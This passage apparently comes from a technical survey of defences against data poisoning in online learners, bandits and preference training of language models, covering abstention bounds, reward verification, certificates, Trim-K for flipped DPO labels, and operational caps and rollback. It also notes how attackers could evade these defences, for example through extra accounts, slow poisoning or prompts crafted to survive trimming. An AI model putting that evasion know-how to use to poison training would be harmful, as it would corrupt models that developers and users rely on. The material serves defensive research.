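A filter that can abstain never makes a mistake if it answers only when every cutoff that fits the past labels gives the same answer. The attacker's emails have correct labels, so they can only narrow the uncertain range between the highest known legitimate score and the lowest known spam score. An honest email falls in that range only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier honest email on its side. Among $n$ honest emails, the chance that the latest is the closest on its side is at most $2/n$. Over 10,000 honest emails, these chances add up to at most about 20 expected abstentions.

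The VC dimension explains why this is possible. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The cutoff rules shatter any single email, but no cutoff marks the lower-scoring of two emails as spam and the higher-scoring one as legitimate. The class of cutoff rules therefore has a VC dimension of 1.

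Abstaining whenever there is any doubt doesn't work for richer classes. Suppose the rule is "spam if the score lies between $a$ and $b$" and the filter has seen only legitimate email. Almost any new score could lie in the spam interval, so the filter would abstain on nearly everything unless it risked some mistakes.

Goel and colleagues decide when to take that risk by measuring how much doubt remains about honest inputs. Let $V$ be the set of rules that still fit the data, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh honest inputs. Their algorithm works with one value of $k$ at a time. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all the values into one measure, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets:

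$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

For each input, the learner works out what $\Theta$ would be if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are more than three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves $\Theta$ larger. A wrong prediction then cuts $\Theta$ by at least a quarter. Since $\Theta$ starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

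$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

The learner abstains on an honest input with probability at most $2/\beta$. It abstains only if the input would extend many shattered sets by one member, and those larger sets already have $\beta$ times the weight in $\Theta$. With $\beta=T=10{,}000$ and $d=3$, it makes at most 96 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two honest inputs, however many inputs the attacker adds. The original algorithm's bounds were of order $d^2\log T$ mistakes and $6d$ honest abstentions.

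These bounds can depend on the VC dimension because the learner doesn't need to resolve every uncertain case an attacker can send. If honest emails almost never score between 0.62 and 0.63, the learner can abstain in that range indefinitely. But it needs to know the distribution of honest inputs to compute $\rho_k$, and it can't simply estimate that distribution from the stream. Blanchard and colleagues consider an estimate that removes each past example and checks whether the remaining labelled examples determine its label. An attacker can send a thousand copies of one email, so that each copy's label is determined by the others. The estimated uncertainty then falls towards zero, although the copies add no information about honest email.

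Without that knowledge, the number of errors grows much faster. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that over $T$ inputs, mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs must together reach order $\sqrt T$, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive in 100 blocks, only one of which is honest, and the learner can't tell which. In each block, one of 100 possible inputs has the opposite label from the rest, so until it appears, each prediction has about a 1% risk of error. Each abstention has a 1% chance of counting, because it counts only if the block is honest. Whether the learner predicts or abstains, the expected total is of order 100.

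*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee without this knowledge for every class of finite VC dimension. For an attacker who fixes his inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues improved the guarantee to a total of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which is the best possible. If the attacker reacts to the learner, the guarantee from Blanchard and colleagues requires classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

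*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also lets the attacker choose the labels. The algorithm uses pairs of rules, called brackets, which answer where the two rules agree and abstain where they differ. A version of Hedge decides which bracket to follow. For linear classifiers and some richer classes, the algorithm can keep both honest abstentions and mistakes beyond those of the best rule to about order $T^{2/3}$. But a mistake here means a prediction that differs from the label the learner receives, so false labels count as true, as false clicks did for Exp3.

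The assumption that abstaining carries no penalty is optimistic. If a person reviews every email the filter abstains on, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers with a million doubtful ones. The theory also assumes that the distribution of honest inputs stays fixed. When readers' habits or the topics of their email change, a learner that relies on the old distribution may keep abstaining on honest inputs it ought to learn from.

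### Checking a few rewards

Bandit learners can use a different kind of trusted information, the true outcome of a few actions. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner check a limited number of uncorrupted rewards through a secure channel or an audit. On the news site, the learner could check the separate click count that the attacker can't alter.

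Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it compares the arms. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most $1/T$, it uses that arm for the remaining rounds and ignores all further feedback, so an attacker who changes that feedback has no effect.

The number of checks is of order

$$\sum_a\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a^2},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is again the gap between an inferior arm $a$ and the best one. For two headlines, suppose the site shows each one $n$ times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse headline gets at least as many clicks with probability at most $\exp(-n\Delta^2)$. With click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, 231 showings of each reduce this to $1/T$ for 10,000 rounds, and 346 do so for a million.

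| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the site checks | 462 | 692 |
| Clicks it loses on average | about 46 | about 69 |
| Clicks UCB1 loses under attack, at least | about 1,900 | about 199,900 |

These figures assume that the site's operators know the size of the gap in advance. Secure-ETC works without this information, but may use more checks. With click rates of 6% and 4%, the same formula gives about 69,000 checks for a million rounds, although a sharper formula for rare clicks would give fewer.

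Rangi and colleagues prove that order $\log T$ checks are necessary as well as sufficient to keep regret at order $\log T$. If the learner can afford only $B$ checks and the attacker can corrupt everything else, the worst-case regret is at least of order

$$T\sqrt{K/B},$$

because $B$ checks can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about $\sqrt{K/B}$. Another of their algorithms, Secure-BARBAR, combines a limited number of checks with the BARBAR method. Against a weak adversary with budget $C$, its extra regret is of order $\min\{C,\,T/\sqrt B\}$ for a fixed number of arms, up to logarithms. The checks therefore help most when the attacker's budget is large.

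Verification protects only against corruption that happens after the point where the site checks. If a fake reader clicks on B, the separate counter correctly records a click. To stop this attack, the site would have to verify the reader instead.

Secure-ETC also can't follow drift, because it stops learning. If the students arrive after it has chosen A, it keeps showing A. The site could repeat the comparison every 10,000 rounds, but over a million rounds this would take 46,200 checks instead of 692. The site could also still notice a change almost 10,000 rounds late.

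### Certificates against attackers who adapt

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage that any permitted attack can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes such limits for attackers who watch the model and choose each poisoned example based on what they see. In each round, the data are poisoned with a fixed probability $v$. The attacker knows everything about the model, but the poisoned examples must come from a permitted set, such as inputs below a set size.

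Write $\theta$ for the model's current weights, $\theta'$ for the weights after the next update, $z$ for the attacker's example and $\ell(\theta)$ for the loss he wants to increase. For any function $\lambda$ of the weights, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

To see why, suppose the expression in braces never exceeds some number $c$. When we add it up over all rounds, the intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel, leaving only the first and last, so the average loss can't stay above $c$. It is hard to find a $\lambda$ that gives a useful limit.

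For example, the site might estimate A's click rate by moving its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new record. Suppose 5% of the records are hostile. Taking $\lambda(\theta)=(\theta-0.6)^2/\eta$ gives a limit on the average squared error of

$$(1-\eta)v^2r^2+\eta\big(vr^2+(1-v)s^2\big),$$

where $r=0.6$ is the furthest that a false record can lie from the true rate and $s^2=0.24$ is the variance of honest clicks. The table takes the square root to express the limit in percentage points.

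| Learning rate $\eta$ | Certified error, at most | Showings to complete 95% of an honest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 points | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 points | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 points | about 30,000 |

An attacker who always records "no click" shifts the estimate by 3 points on average, so at the slowest learning rate he gains almost nothing by adapting his attack. But slowing the learner further can't remove those 3 points, and each tenfold cut in the learning rate makes the site ten times slower to respond to changes in its readers' behaviour.

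Bose and colleagues use their certificates to choose a learner's settings. They tested linear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small) using pairs of classes that they left out of the tests. All the attacks they tried did less damage than the certified limit. Their method also worked for a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer, and they found that poorly chosen settings left this model vulnerable.

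A certificate may overstate the danger, because exact answers can be very hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a dataset's exact robustness to changed labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so it computes upper and lower bounds instead. Bose and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the assumed share of hostile data, and no longer applies if the certificate allows for 5% and the attacker supplies 10%. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

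### Training on preferences with flipped labels

When a model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, an attacker can flip a pair so that the worse answer appears preferred. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a property of the data that flipping labels can't change. For a suitable linear model, each flip changes a pair's effect on the weights by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate the largest possible effects without knowing which labels are false.

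Their main method, Trim-$K$, removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would have the most effect if flipped. Write $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th largest effect, $\delta$ for the largest among the pairs that remain, and $N$ for the total number of pairs. If the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels, the error in the training gradient is at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

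The first term bounds the harm from discarding honest data, and the second bounds the harm from the remaining false labels. A softer version gives the riskiest pairs less weight instead of removing them.

They tested the methods on 160,000 pairs of human preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the most effect, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. Trimming works especially well against this attack because the attack targets the kind of pairs that trimming removes.

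Trimming helped much less against a targeted attack, reducing the divergence from 0.1296 with regularization alone to 0.1176. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the defense could do more harm than the attack, because it also discards honest preferences. The developer also has to supply $K$. The guarantee doesn't apply if $K$ is too low, and the model loses useful data if it is too high.

The guarantee covers linear models with fixed features, not the full training of a chatbot. It also assumes that the attacker only flips labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, however, the attacker writes his own prompts, so he influences which answers he compares and how different they are. He could try to produce pairs that trimming would keep.

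### Caps, delays, trusted tests and rollback

A company can also restrict how user data reach the model, whatever learning algorithm the model uses. There is less evidence for these restrictions than for filtering or trimming.

| Measure | Evidence | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each user's influence | Advice from Google, and a proof for one tuning method | Opens more accounts |
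| Delay before training on new data | A plausible argument | Uses data that still look ordinary after the delay |
| Fixed trusted test set | Advice from Google | Targets behavior that the test doesn't cover |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A proof for the centroid detector, and OpenAI's experience with an accidental failure | Poisons slowly, so that recent versions are already affected |

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) contains the proof for influence limits. Suppose a company improves a language model over $b$ rounds, with preferences from $s$ users, and an attacker controls $m$ of them in each round. The probability that he changes the final model is at most

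$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

With a million users and ten rounds, ten false preferences per round have at most about an 8% chance of changing the result. With 100 per round, the limit is 80%, which is little protection. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

The news site has 10,000 genuine readers a day, and an attacker needs about 3,640 fake visits to imitate the arrival of the students. With no limit on visits, one account could make all of them. If the site counts only one visit per account per day, the attacker needs about 3,640 accounts. This limit also reduces the influence of loyal readers who visit ten times a day.

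The site could also limit how fast its estimates change. When the students arrive, the estimates for A and B must move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 before the site switches, and it loses 0.12 clicks per reader until then.

| Largest change per day | Days before the site switches | Clicks lost if the students are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 10 | 12,000 |
| 0.2 points | 50 | 60,000 |

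If the students are fake, the site has the same number of days to discover the attack. But the cap only postpones the switch unless the site uses those days to collect trusted information, such as clicks from readers it knows are genuine. If the site can do this in a day, it gains little from a ten-day delay.

Rollback can repair damage that these checks miss, but only if the operator kept a clean version and knows when the poisoning began. It also discards what the model has learned from honest users since that version was saved. If the site restores a version from just before an attack that began 30 days ago, the model loses what it learned about users' changing tastes in those 30 days. It can relearn this from the stored data only after the site has separated the honest records from the attacker's.
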